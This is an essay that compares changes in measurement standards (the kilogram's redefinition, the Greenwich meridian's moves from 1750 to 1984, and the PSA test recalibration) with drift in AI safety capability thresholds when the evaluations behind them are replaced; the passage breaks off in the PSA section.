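# How a standard shifts when its measuring instrument changes: the Greenwich meridian and AI safety thresholds

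## How a standard can shift while its wording stays the same

A standard of measurement usually has two parts. The wording defines a unit, a line or a limit, and an instrument, object or test supplies the numbers. Instruments wear out, and people replace them with better ones, often without changing the wording. Metrologists, who study measurement, have often faced the question of whether such a replacement changes the standard.

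The line of zero longitude moved whenever astronomers began marking it with a new telescope, though everyone still called it the Greenwich meridian. AI safety thresholds may shift in a similar way. Companies that build the most capable AI models have published levels of ability at which they plan stronger precautions, and they use tests to decide whether a model has reached such a level. These tests go out of date quickly, and it is an open question whether the levels move when the tests change. The comparison with Greenwich may well fail, because "dangerous ability" has no physical location as a telescope does.

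### Definition, realisation and measuring procedure

In English, "standard" can mean a written specification or a thing to measure against. French has separate words for these, *norme* and *étalon*. The international vocabulary of metrology, kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement standard* only in the sense of *étalon*, as the "realization of the definition of a given quantity".

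The definition is the wording, and the realisation is whatever puts it into practice. JCGM distinguishes three ways to realise a unit. A laboratory can produce the unit from its definition, set up a highly repeatable physical effect (such as a stabilised laser for the metre), or adopt an object as the reference.

A measuring procedure includes more than the instrument. JCGM also counts any calculation that leads to the result. For a test of an AI model, the procedure includes the tasks, equipment, test conditions, scoring and statistical analysis. So a tester who scores the same answers with a new formula has changed the procedure.

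### The kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined by a single metal cylinder. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) quotes the definition, which says the unit "is equal to the mass of the international prototype of the kilogram". The prototype, kept in a vault near Paris, is about 39 millimetres high and wide and made of nine parts platinum to one part iridium. Because this object was both the definition of the unit and its physical realisation, it would still have had a mass of exactly one kilogram if it had lost some metal, and the mass of everything else, expressed in kilograms, would have risen slightly.

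Something like this may have happened on a tiny scale. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept six official copies beside the prototype and compared them with it around 1990. Over a hundred years, most had gained about 50 micrograms relative to the prototype, or five parts in a hundred million. Of 27 other prototypes in the same exercise, 22 had also gained mass relative to it. Davis could not tell whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it, and nobody had a plausible mechanism for either.

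The trend did not continue when BIPM repeated the comparison in 2014. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that the gap between the prototype and its official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram since the previous round. But the working standards that BIPM used for routine calibrations all had lower masses than at their last comparison with the prototype, and the unit BIPM maintained with them was off by 35 micrograms. The definition of the kilogram had stayed the same while the working standards drifted.

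Applying the definition of the kilogram required a cleaning procedure, because prototypes collect dirt. Many gain 1 or 2 micrograms a month in the first months after a wash. At the time of the 1990 comparison, the international committee in charge therefore decided to interpret the definition as referring to the prototype's mass just after cleaning by BIPM's method, a rub with a solvent-soaked chamois followed by a steam wash. In 2014, this cleaning removed 16.8 micrograms from the prototype. The committee's decision left the wording of the definition unchanged, but a dirty prototype no longer had a mass of exactly one kilogram.

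A new definition of the kilogram came into force on 20 May 2019. It fixes the Planck constant, a basic constant of quantum physics, at exactly 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, and the kilogram follows from that number together with the definitions of the metre and the second. Physicists used to measure the constant and treat the cylinder's mass as exact, but they now have to measure the cylinder's mass instead. Metrologists chose the constant's value so that the cylinder's mass was still 1 kilogram, to within 10 micrograms, on the day of the change. NIST's *SP 330*, the official text on the units as published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that a defining constant "disconnects definition from realization", so laboratories can invent better apparatus without anyone having to redefine the unit.

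Realising the kilogram requires apparatus, because the unit is defined by a constant rather than by an object that can be put on a balance. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), the official guide to realising the unit, recognises two independent methods.

The Kibble balance works in two steps. First, a current I through a coil in a magnetic field holds up an object, so that mg = IBl, where m is the object's mass, g the acceleration of gravity, B the strength of the field and l the length of the wire. Then the operator moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage, U = vBl. Combining the two equations eliminates B and l and leaves mgv = IU. Physicists can measure the current and the voltage using quantum effects whose size depends on the Planck constant, which ties the mass to the definition of the kilogram.

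The other method is to count atoms. A laboratory takes a nearly perfect silicon sphere of about one kilogram and calculates how many atoms it contains from its volume and the spacing of its crystal lattice. The laboratory then multiplies that number by the mass of a single atom, which is known very accurately in terms of the Planck constant.

The results do not agree as well as they should. Stock, Davidson and Fang (2022), in *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition*, report that with the experiments as they stood in 2017, kilograms from different laboratories would have differed by up to 70 micrograms, more than the copies had gained on the prototype in a century. For now, laboratories therefore share a "consensus value", which averages several rounds of comparison. By this value, the old cylinder had a mass of 1 kilogram minus 2 micrograms in 2021 and minus 7 in 2023. Stock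 and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, give minus 12 from March 2026. The newest average alone would have put it at about minus 15, but the committee responsible limited the change to 5 micrograms to keep the value stable.

The official mass of one piece of metal has changed three times while the definition of the kilogram has stayed the same. The estimate changed but the kilogram did not, because physicists can correct their apparatus against the constant in the definition. Under the old definition, no experiment could have shown the prototype to be wrong.

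### Capability thresholds for AI

AI safety policies set limits called capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer takes new precautions. Developers mostly set these levels themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve company policies. Nine of them have capability thresholds, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The dangers listed most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches a threshold, the policies call for tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and restrictions on what users can get it to do. Most of the policies also call for halting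 release, or even development, if the precautions are not ready. Lawmakers have since begun to use thresholds too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for risk tiers that are "measurable".

Most AI safety thresholds are written descriptions that have to be turned into tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It contains no score, so somebody has to choose the questions, decide what tools the model may use, mark the answers, and settle how much help is "significant". Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which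 evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, rely more on numerical benchmarks.

There is a good case for leaving the tests open, since a test written for 2023 models would reveal little about 2026 models. But leaving them open also means the procedure can change without anyone editing the policy.

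### The effective threshold

The possible effect of such a change is easy to state exactly. Suppose a model has ability a, and a procedure P turns that ability into a score, f_P(a). Suppose too that more ability always brings a higher score. The testers pick a cutoff c, the score that they take to mark the threshold, and action follows once the score reaches c. Action therefore begins at the ability a_P for which

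f_P(a_P) = c

This a_P is the effective threshold. It may or may not be the level that the people who wrote the policy had in mind.

Now the testers replace P with a new procedure Q and keep the cutoff. Action begins at a different ability, a_Q, for which

f_Q(a_Q) = c

The effective thresholds a_P and a_Q are equal only if both procedures give the score c at the same ability, and nothing guarantees that. The difference, a_Q − a_P, is threshold drift, a change in the effective threshold caused by a new procedure rather than by a decision to move the threshold.

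For example, suppose ability a runs from 10 to 100. The old test gives a score of f_P(a) = a − 10, the new one gives f_Q(a) = a/2 + 30, and the cutoff is 50 on both.

| Ability of the model | Score on old test P | Score on new test Q |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 55 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 80 | 70 | 70 |

A model needs an ability of 60 to trigger action on the old test, P, but only 40 on the new one, Q. A model with an ability of 50 therefore requires extra precautions under Q but not under P, although the model, the policy and the cutoff of 50 have not changed. To keep the effective threshold at an ability of 60, the testers would have to raise the cutoff to f_Q(60), which is 60. In the bottom row, both tests give a score of 70 to a model with an ability of 80, so a company that tried them only on its strongest model would conclude that they were interchangeable.

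Here the drift makes the policy stricter. Switching from Q to P instead would be more worrying for a safety policy, because the effective threshold would rise from 40 to 60 and the company could release every model in between without the precautions that the earlier test would have triggered.

The formula can't be used to detect drift, because nobody can measure a model's ability, *a*, directly. Testers have only the scores in the table's other columns, and they have both scores only for models they have run on both tests. The formula also treats ability as a single quantity. If the new test rewards somewhat different skills, one model will gain from the switch while another loses, and no choice of cutoff will return every model to the side it was on before. Metrologists are better off in this respect, because a Kibble balance and a silicon sphere measure the same property.

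### Definition, procedure, object and action

If this year's model triggers action and last year's did not, the simplest explanation is that the new model is more capable and the threshold is working as intended. The difference alone does not prove that the standard has drifted.

A standard can also change because its definition is revised, as the kilogram's was in 2019. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger it had in mind more closely, and it recorded the change in its public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). People can argue about a revision like that because they can compare the old wording with the new.

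The action that a threshold triggers can also change, even when the threshold and the way it is measured stay the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry but cannot promise to follow alone.

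Threshold drift comes only from changes in the procedure. Anthropic described a possible example in October 2024. It had replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, but had not amended the policy, whose text was ambiguous about whether an amendment was required. The company believed that the new tasks gave a stronger assessment of the same benchmark, which was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Even if they did, the effective threshold may have moved, because a more accurate test can begin to trigger action at a different level of ability from the old one.

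Changes in the object being measured and in the procedure tend to happen together. A developer often adopts a new test because the old one has become too easy for its latest model, so a single score reflects both changes. BIPM could find its 35-microgram error because it still had the old prototype in its vault and could weigh the working standards against it again.

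## Greenwich: three moves of the zero line, from 1750 to 1984

Longitude has no natural starting point like the equator, so somebody has to choose a north–south line and call it zero. At the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, a telescope marked that line from 1721. The line moved in 1750 and again in 1851, when the Astronomer Royal, who ran the observatory, set up a new telescope in a different spot. The third move, in 1984, was bigger than the first two combined and didn't involve relocating a telescope. The international bureau in charge of astronomical time had switched from optical telescopes to lasers and radio astronomy, and the zero line moved about 102 metres east.

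### How a telescope marks a line and gives the time

A transit telescope swings only up and down, on a horizontal axle held between stone piers to its east and west. It therefore sweeps out a single vertical plane running north and south, which is the plane of the meridian. As the Earth rotates, stars drift across this plane, and the observer records when each one passes the centre of the view. Astronomers call this passage a transit.

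Astronomers kept the plane upright by levelling the axle with a spirit level or a pool of mercury, which gravity keeps flat. To make the plane run exactly north and south, they watched stars close to the pole, which never set and so cross the meridian twice a day, once above the pole and once below it. If the telescope pointed slightly to one side of north, the waits between crossings were alternately too long and too short, so the astronomers adjusted it until the waits were equal.

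The same instrument gives the time. Astronomers know from long observation when certain bright "clock stars" should cross the meridian, so a crossing that seems early or late shows how far off the observatory's clock is. According to *The Airy Transit Circle*, a page on The Greenwich Meridian, a website about the line's history, the observatory was observing some 67 of these stars in 1851. The clock kept sidereal time, which is time measured by the stars, and the staff calculated Greenwich Mean Time from it.

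Longitude is then a difference between two local times. The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour, which comes to 15 arcseconds in each second of time (an arcsecond, written ″, is 1/3600 of a degree). On the ground at the latitude of Greenwich, an arcsecond of longitude is about 19.3 metres. So

1 second of time = 15″ of longitude ≈ 290 metres

When the telescope moves east, stars cross the new line slightly sooner than they crossed the old one, so Greenwich time jumps ahead by the same amount.

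### From Halley's telescope to Airy's

Edmond Halley, the second Astronomer Royal, acquired the observatory's first transit telescope in 1721. It was five feet long and stood in the far north-west corner of the site. He used it mainly to establish a meridian for adjusting his other instruments, especially a large quadrant that arrived in 1725.

Halley's successor, James Bradley, found the telescope unsatisfactory and ordered an eight-foot replacement, which he put in a new building to the east. It came into use in 1750. George Airy, the seventh Astronomer Royal, installed the next telescope to occupy a new position, and its first published observation dates from 1851. According to the website The Greenwich Meridian, Bradley's telescope stood just under six metres west of Airy's, and Halley's stood roughly 43 metres west of Airy's. The total shift of roughly 43 metres therefore came from two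 new telescopes, about a century apart, and the first accounted for roughly 37 metres of it.

| Year | Change of telescope | Move of the zero line | In longitude | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | Halley's to Bradley's | about 37 m east | 1.9″ | 0.13 s |
| 1816 | Bradley's to Pond's | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1851 | Pond's to Airy's | just under 6 m east | 0.3″ | 0.02 s |
| 1721–1851 | Halley's to Airy's | about 43 m east | 2.2″ | 0.15 s |

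In 1816 John Pond, the sixth Astronomer Royal, replaced Bradley's telescope with a bigger one, ten feet long, but mounted it in the same position on raised piers. The zero line stayed where it was, because a new telescope moved the line only if it was mounted somewhere else.

It is hard to say where the line ran before 1721, although John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, and his colleagues spoke of the "Meridian of Greenwich". They set their clocks by the Sun from the upstairs Octagon Room, taking noon as the midpoint between the times when the Sun reached the same height in the morning and afternoon. Flamsteed's wall-mounted instruments stood outside in a small building and were only roughly aligned. The eight guidebooks the observatory has published since 1960 disagree on which instrument, if any, defined the meridian in his day. According to the website, he and his peers thought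 of it as a broad line through the middle of the Octagon Room. That seems sensible, because a gap of a few metres between instruments changed the time by a tiny fraction of a second, which nobody could then have measured.

### What astronomers could detect

Airy's six-metre move could be measured on the ground with a tape, but astronomers had only stars and clocks to go by. According to a plaque at the observatory, which Open Plaques' *The Bradley Meridian* reproduces, the move equalled a fiftieth of a second, too little for nineteenth-century astronomers to measure.

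*‘A thorn in the side of European geodesy’* (Kershaw, 2014) traces the nineteenth-century effort to measure the difference in longitude between Greenwich and Paris. In the 1820s and 1830s, while Bradley's line stayed fixed, triangulation across the Channel gave a difference of 9 minutes 20.18 seconds. Observations of the Moon gave 9 minutes 20.5 seconds, chronometers carried between the observatories gave 9 minutes 21.28 seconds, and signal rockets gave 9 minutes 21.5 seconds. The highest and lowest figures differ by 1.3 seconds, or nearly 400 metres on the ground at Greenwich. The whole distance from Halley's telescope to Airy's would have been too small to detect within that spread.

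In 1888 a British and a French team measured the difference together by electric telegraph, which was supposed to settle the matter. The British got 20.85 seconds and the French 21.04. The gap, about 55 metres, was larger than the moves of 1750 and 1851 combined, and a repeat in 1892 also failed to produce agreement. The two sides did not come close until 1902, when they got 20.93 and 20.97 seconds. That gap was still twice the distance between Bradley's telescope and Airy's. Kershaw thinks the evidence for this last success was "far from clear-cut".

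The early moves did no harm for most purposes of the time because other measurements were too imprecise to be affected. A ship's navigator could not have noticed them. But as those measurements improved, the same six-metre shift could start to matter.

### The Ordnance Survey kept the old line

Mapmakers could have noticed the change. Britain's Ordnance Survey published its first map in 1801 and took its zero of longitude from Bradley's telescope, which was then in use. When Airy's telescope replaced it half a century later, the Survey kept Bradley's line as the zero for its maps, and it still does.

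People forgot that Ordnance Survey maps were based on Bradley's meridian, so the two standards coexisted without a public dispute. The Greenwich Meridian's *Coordinates and Other Data on this Website* recounts that everyone had long believed the maps were based on Airy's meridian, and that the mistake was discovered only in the 1950s, when surveyors remeasured the whole country. By then people had used the maps to place meridian monuments all over England. Most of these stand on Bradley's line, although their builders were aiming for Airy's. A pillar at Chingford, on the edge of Epping Forest, also marks Bradley's line, but it dates from 1824, before Airy's existed. Old Hampshire Mapped describes a plaque on the pillar that directs visitors to a second obelisk, 5.79 metres to the east, which marks Airy's line.

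For about a century, Britain had two zero lines, both called the Greenwich meridian, and they were far enough apart for any surveyor to measure the difference. No instrument was faulty. The maps were consistent with one another, so the discrepancy didn't show in ordinary use and was found only through a fresh survey. Surveyors could then convert between the two lines with a single correction, because the distance between them is fixed at any given latitude.

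### How fixed was the definition?

One objection to calling the first two moves drift is that a standard can drift from its wording only if it has one, and before 1884 no international text specified where zero was. By custom, the Greenwich meridian ran through whichever transit telescope the observatory treated as its principal one. The moves in 1750 and 1851 followed that custom.

Black, Gebel and Newton's *The Centenary of the Prime Meridian and of International Standard Time* lists at least eleven zero lines that ships used in the nineteenth century, including Paris, Cadiz, Naples and Stockholm. Most ships used Greenwich (65 per cent of ships and 72 per cent of tonnage), largely because navigators trusted its almanacs and its time. In October 1884, 41 delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to agree on a single line. They voted 22 to 1, with two abstentions, to propose that longitude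 start from the line through the "centre of the transit instrument" at Greenwich.

The delegates named the centre of a particular telescope rather than the observatory or the town. That made Airy's telescope part of the definition of zero longitude, much as a metal cylinder was about to become the definition of the kilogram. If Airy's successor had installed a new transit telescope ten metres away in 1890, the delegates' wording could have been read as moving zero to the new telescope, as had happened in 1851, or as keeping it at the old spot.

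Nobody had to settle this, since Airy's telescope stayed in use until 1954. But a similar issue came up in the 1920s, because the delegates had also called for a universal day that would begin for all the world at mean midnight on the new zero meridian. Airy's telescope therefore defined both where longitude began and when the day began, and it turned out to be better at defining longitude.

In October 1926 the observatory began using a second, smaller telescope, Transit B. Unlike Airy's, it could be lifted out and turned round in its mountings, which helps an observer find errors in the optics. The staff compared the two telescopes, allowing for the distance between them, and found that their times differed by roughly a tenth of a second. Time signals from other observatories suggested that the fault lay with Airy's telescope, and from July 1927 Greenwich took its time from Transit B. *The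 Collimation Error of the Airy Transit Circle* (Gething, 1954) later confirmed the fault. The observatory had been getting the telescope's collimation slightly wrong, the small angle by which the line of sight departs from a right angle to the axle. Gething compared about a thousand pairs of star crossings from 1922 to 1938. For the period after the switch, they gave an error of 0.24″ (probable error 0.10″), which would account for about 0.06 seconds of the difference.

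The telescope was wearing out in other ways too. Spencer Jones (1954), in *Greenwich Meridian Observations*, reported that Airy had made no provision for levelling it because he thought it would never need any. It needed none for seventy years. After a very dry summer in 1921, the eastern pier began to sink for reasons nobody understood, and the staff had to raise the bearing on that side with packing almost every year.

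A tenth of a second corresponds to about 29 metres, five times the move of 1851. Yet the zero of longitude did not move in 1927, because the delegates had defined it by the telescope's location, which a misjudged line of sight does not change. Airy's telescope could still give the wrong time for a star's crossing of the meridian, and other observatories were able to detect that error.

By then the telescope was also becoming less important for longitude. The Bureau International de l'Heure (BIH), an international time bureau in Paris, had existed since 1912, when the first radio time signals turned out to disagree. *Why the Greenwich meridian moved* (2015), by Stephen Malys, a geodesist at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and four colleagues, describes how the bureau's method changed. In 1929 it stopped relying on Greenwich alone for world time and began to use a "mean observatory",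 a weighted average of many observatories, including Greenwich, with weights that could change from year to year.

The usual histories leave out a move in 1968. The Earth's axis wanders by some metres relative to the ground, so the bureau needed an agreed average position for the pole, and that year it adopted a new one. This change alone would have put a small step into the time from every observatory, so the bureau adjusted all their longitudes on paper to prevent it. Airy's telescope was no longer one of its stations, but Malys and colleagues calculate that its longitude would have gone from zero to 0.2927″ west, a shift of about six metres, which is as large as the move of 1851.

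By this time people in the field could disagree about what defined zero. The astronomer Bernard Guinot observed in *Comments on the terrestrial pole of reference, the origin of the longitudes* that nobody had defined it precisely. The line was supposed to pass through a particular point of the old observatory, but in practice that was impossible, and zero was implicitly tied to the BIH's own list of longitudes. In 1984, Black and his co-authors still held that the brass strip in the observatory courtyard governed the longitudes of the bureau's stations. They called such a physical mark a guarantee that geodesy, the science of measuring the Earth, would "have a longitude anchor". Guinot's view was the more accurate one, since that same year the bureau adopted a system in which the brass strip was 102 metres from zero.

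### Why zero moved 102 metres in 1984

Tourists at Greenwich often notice that their phones do not show zero longitude on the meridian line. Satellite navigation puts Airy's telescope at 5.3″ west, and the reading reaches zero about 102 metres further east. *Prime Meridian on the move*, by Malys, Seago and colleagues, points out that zero had reached its present position before GPS was in operation, although many people blamed GPS for the shift. The US Defense Mapping Agency adopted the orientation of a new scientific reference system, the BIH Terrestrial System 1984, and GPS inherited it.

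An astronomer who levels a telescope with a pool of mercury uses gravity to define which way is up. But the Earth's mass is unevenly spread, so in most places a plumb line hangs at a slight angle to the perpendicular of the smooth ellipsoid that geodesists use as a model of the Earth. This angle is called the deflection of the vertical. At Greenwich, "up" leans slightly to the east, so the vertical plane through Airy's telescope, extended downwards, passes to the west of the Earth's centre of mass.

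This did not matter to Airy, who could not locate the Earth's centre to better than several hundred metres, but it mattered a great deal in 1984 because satellites orbit the centre of mass. Coordinates derived from tracking them start from that point, so every plane of longitude has to pass through it. The new system relied on laser ranging to satellites and the Moon, and on widely separated radio telescopes observing the same distant sources, so it did not need a pool of mercury at Greenwich.

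The bureau also wanted to keep its record of astronomical time continuous. This record, called UT1, succeeded Greenwich Mean Time and measures how far the Earth has turned. It depends on the direction the zero plane faces among the stars. Moving the plane a hundred metres to one side without turning it does not affect UT1, because the stars are so far away that two parallel planes sweep past them at the same moment. The new plane therefore had to be parallel to Airy's.

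The bureau had accepted that the meridian plane must be parallel to Airy's and pass through the Earth's centre of mass. Only one plane meets both requirements, so the line had to go where that plane reaches the ground, about 102 metres east of the telescope.

The size of the shift can be checked with a short calculation. Geodesists write the east–west deflection as

η = (Λ − λ) cos φ

where Λ is the longitude that a levelled telescope gives, λ the longitude measured from the Earth's centre, and φ the latitude. For Airy's telescope Λ is zero, λ is −5.3″ (minus because it is west) and φ is about 51.5°, so

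η = 5.3″ × 0.62 ≈ 3.3″

A tilt of 3.3″ is about one part in 62,000, so over the roughly 6,390 kilometres down to the Earth's axis, it shifts the plane by about 102 metres.

### The jump that the bureau avoided

Suppose the bureau had decided the other way and kept Airy's telescope at zero. The new plane would still have had to pass through the centre of mass, so it would have had to swing round by 5.3″ to the west. A plane that faces further west meets each star later. At 15″ to the second,

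5.3 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.35 seconds

The official formula gives the same answer. As *The IAU Resolutions on Astronomical Reference Systems, Time Scales, and Earth Rotation* sets out, the angle θ through which the Earth has turned is

θ = 2π (0.7790572732640 + 1.00273781191135448 D)

where D is the number of UT1 days since noon on 1 January 2000. A full turn is 1,296,000″. Taking 5.3″ off θ therefore takes 5.3 ÷ 1,296,000 ÷ 1.0027 of a day off UT1, or 0.352 seconds. On the day of the change, UT1 would have dropped back by about a third of a second although the Earth had done nothing unusual. Anyone who later studied its rotation would have had to remove a step that came from the paperwork.

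Nobody in Bradley's day could have detected a jump of a third of a second, but it is enormous by modern standards. IGS's *Explanatory Supplement 1997* gives the agreement between the present terrestrial system and the bureau's system of 1984 as 0.003″, or two ten-thousandths of a second of time, so the jump would have been well over a thousand times as large.

Rotating the meridian plane would also have shifted every longitude in the new system by 5.3″, or about 164 metres at the equator. The change from astronomical to satellite longitudes did not noticeably rotate the world's grid, but it changed the coordinates of individual observatories, each according to how far the direction of gravity is deflected there.

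If an astronomer set up an old-fashioned transit telescope on the GPS line and levelled it by gravity, it would point about 5″ of longitude too far east, and stars would cross it about 0.35 seconds before the predicted time. Minchin (2016) clears up the misunderstanding that this means the GPS line keeps the wrong time. The GPS line is correct for measurements from the centre of the Earth and Airy's is correct for instruments levelled by gravity, so using either line with the other's method produces an error.

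### How strong is the evidence?

The first full analysis of the move appeared in 2015, three decades later. Malys and his colleagues reconstructed the reasons from old reports and a modern model of the Earth's gravity, and their account is worth checking.

It does well against its rivals. Malys (2015), in a slide talk also called *Why the Greenwich Meridian Moved*, crossed out seven other explanations, including GPS, errors in the bureau's work, the observatory's departure for Sussex in the 1950s and the drift of the continents. The last is easy to rule out on the back of an envelope. Britain moves north-east by about 2.5 centimetres a year, which makes 2.5 metres in a century, and the shift to be explained is 102. (The telescope is still moving, so the gap is slowly closing.)

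The gravity model predicts a deflection of the right size and in the right direction. A second test used the old coordinates of many other observatories that had contributed to astronomical time. If the whole grid had shifted by 5.3″, all of them should have shown the same offset, and they did not. This test is more persuasive because it does not depend on conditions at a single site.

The model is less precise than some confident retellings suggest. Minchin gives the telescope's astronomical longitude, after correcting its modern position for the deflection, as 0.19″ with an uncertainty of 0.47″. That is consistent with zero, but the uncertainty is equivalent to nine metres. This is precise enough to explain a shift of 102 metres, but not to detect one as small as the shift in 1851 or the one on paper in 1968. When Malys and his colleagues write that the orientation of the plane is "essentially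 unchanged", they leave room for a difference of a few metres.

In 1969 George Gebel and a colleague used Transit, the US Navy's first satellite navigation system, to find the longitude of Airy's telescope, and got 5.64″ instead of zero. They suspected that the deflection of the vertical caused the offset, and they were largely right. But the zero of their system came from a regional land survey of an antenna site in Maryland, and Malys and his colleagues say it was close to the bureau's zero by chance. A different survey could have given another offset, and their explanation would then have looked wrong.

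### Place or direction

A contributor to the tz mailing list's *Potted history of timekeeping from the BBC* (2017) thought the Greenwich meridian did not move in 1984, because "the meridian is a direction, not a place". Malys and his colleagues lean the same way, concluding that the recommendation of 1884 has been "practically maintained".

The claim that the line has stayed put is fair for timekeeping but generous for longitude. The delegates in Washington asked for a line through the centre of a particular instrument, and the present line misses it by about 100 metres. Kenneth Seidelmann, who co-wrote the paper, suggested in a University of Virginia announcement that Greenwich Park might put up a new marker, which would be an odd suggestion if the line had not moved.

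Until 1984, zero longitude could be read as a place on the ground or as a direction among the stars, and the two readings always agreed. When Bradley and Airy put their telescopes further east, the place and the direction shifted by matching amounts. The observatory kept only the custom that zero lay at the main transit telescope. As long as every telescope took its vertical from gravity, nobody had to decide whether that custom referred to the place or the direction. Satellite methods made the decision necessary, because zero could stay at the telescope or UT1 could stay continuous, but not both, however accurate the measurements.

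The bureau chose well, since confusing tourists at one observatory did less harm than interrupting a worldwide record would have.

Anyone who replaces an AI test faces the same kind of choice, but the old and new tests may not measure a common quantity like UT1.

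## Prostate cancer blood tests: an unchanged cutoff on a recalibrated scale

A medical cutoff differs from the Greenwich meridian because doctors act when a patient's result crosses it, so a shift in the scale changes who gets further tests. One such shift followed a 1999 decision to give a common blood test for prostate cancer a new international reference. On one widely used version of the test, readings from the same blood fell by a fifth to a quarter, but many hospitals kept the old cutoff.

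### The test and its cutoff

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein made by the prostate gland, and a little of it gets into the blood. The level tends to rise with cancer, but it also rises with harmless enlargement or inflammation of the gland, so a high reading is only a reason to look further. Doctors traditionally followed up with a biopsy, using a needle to take samples of the prostate. The customary cutoff was 4.0 nanograms of PSA per millilitre of blood (ng/ml).

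In 1986, a PSA test made by the San Diego company Hybritech became the first to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The cutoff of 4.0 dates from the same year and was based on Hybritech's own study, according to *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays* (Kaufmann, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2024). A trial of 6,630 men later supported the cutoff. Other manufacturers then developed tests that referred to Hybritech's standard, and they promoted the same cutoff.

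In a PSA test, antibodies attach to the PSA protein and produce a signal. The analyser converts this signal into a concentration by comparing it with the signals from calibrators, which are samples whose PSA concentration the manufacturer states. If the manufacturer lowered every calibrator's stated concentration by a fifth, every patient's reading would also fall by a fifth.

### Why the readings fell

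By the 1990s it was clear that different manufacturers' PSA tests could give very different results for the same blood. One reason was that some tests responded more strongly to free PSA than to PSA bound to another protein, which is the more common form in blood. Men with benign prostate enlargement have a higher proportion of free PSA, so those tests overstated their levels. In 1999 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a shared reference preparation, coded 96/670, which contains nine parts bound PSA to one part free.

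The new preparation also changed the size of the unit in practice: the same amount of protein was now measured as fewer nanograms. Blanchet and Brinkmann (2008), in *The Clinical Impact of WHO Standardization of PSA Assays*, trace this to the extinction coefficient, a measure of how strongly a protein absorbs light, which chemists use to calculate its concentration in a solution. The developers of the WHO preparation used a different coefficient from Hybritech's.

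The size of the drop is well established for Beckman Coulter's test, the successor to Hybritech's, which laboratories could run with either calibration. Jansen, Roobol-Bouts and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical impact of new prostate-specific antigen WHO standardization on biopsy rates*, measured 106 blood samples both ways and got readings 20.3 per cent lower on the WHO scale. A study of 641 patients in Berlin, which Blanchet and Brinkmann describe, reported a gap of 27 per cent of the average of the two readings, or about 24 per cent of the old reading. Stephan, Bangma and colleagues (2009), in *20-25% lower concentrations of total and free prostate-specific antigen (PSA) after calibration*, compared data from 1,098 patients at four centres and found drops of 20 to 25 per cent at each. These studies share some researchers and all used the same manufacturer's equipment, so they provide little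 evidence about other tests.

### The men who dropped below 4.0

Jansen and colleagues used their 106 double measurements to work out what would have happened to 5,865 men if their readings had been on the WHO scale. With the cutoff still at 4.0, doctors would have done 19 per cent fewer biopsies and found 20 per cent fewer cancers. The two percentages are almost the same, so the skipped biopsies would have been about as likely to find cancer as the rest.

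When an abnormal physical examination or ultrasound scan could also lead to a biopsy, the number of cancers found fell by 11 per cent instead of 20.

Blanchet and Brinkmann report a similar comparison using the trial of 6,630 men that had originally supported the cutoff. Its doctors had found 255 cancers, 208 of them in men with readings above 4.0 on the Hybritech scale. Only 170 of those men would have been above 4.0 on the WHO scale, so the unchanged cutoff would have missed 38 cancers that the old test had flagged. Both researchers worked for Beckman Coulter, but the university hospital studies support the same conclusion.

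The test distinguished cancer from benign disease equally well under the WHO calibration and the old one. The Berlin team plotted the share of cancers flagged against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff, and the curves for the two calibrations overlapped completely. But at a cutoff of 4.0, the test flagged 76 per cent of the cancers on the old scale and only 55 per cent on the new one, a drop that a laboratory would have missed if it had checked only how well the test separated the two groups. Lowering the cutoff to 3.0 on the new scale brought the figure back to 76 per cent.

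Fewer biopsies are not always bad for patients, since many prostate cancers grow too slowly to do harm. *PSA Screening at 20 Years* (McCrear, 2026) describes an evidence review which found that repeated screening from ages 55 to 69 prevents about 2 prostate cancer deaths over 20 years per 1,000 men invited, but also leads to false alarms and diagnoses of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Someone could reasonably have argued for a higher cutoff on those grounds, but the recalibration in effect raised it without anyone making that argument.

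### The adjusted cutoff

Fillée (2010), in *Prostate cancer screening*, measured blood from 150 patients on both scales and fitted a line for converting one reading to the other:

WHO reading = 0.81 × Hybritech reading + 0.04

A man with a Hybritech reading of 4.2 was just above the cutoff of 4.0. His reading on the WHO scale would be 0.81 × 4.2 + 0.04, or 3.44, which is below the cutoff. To reach 4.0 on the WHO scale, he would need a Hybritech reading of (4.0 − 0.04) ÷ 0.81, or about 4.9. The effective threshold had therefore risen from 4.0 to about 4.9 on the Hybritech scale.

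To fix this, Blanchet and Brinkmann proposed lowering the cutoff for this test to 3.1, which by their figures recovered all 38 of the missing cancers. The table applies Fillée's formula to five imaginary patients.

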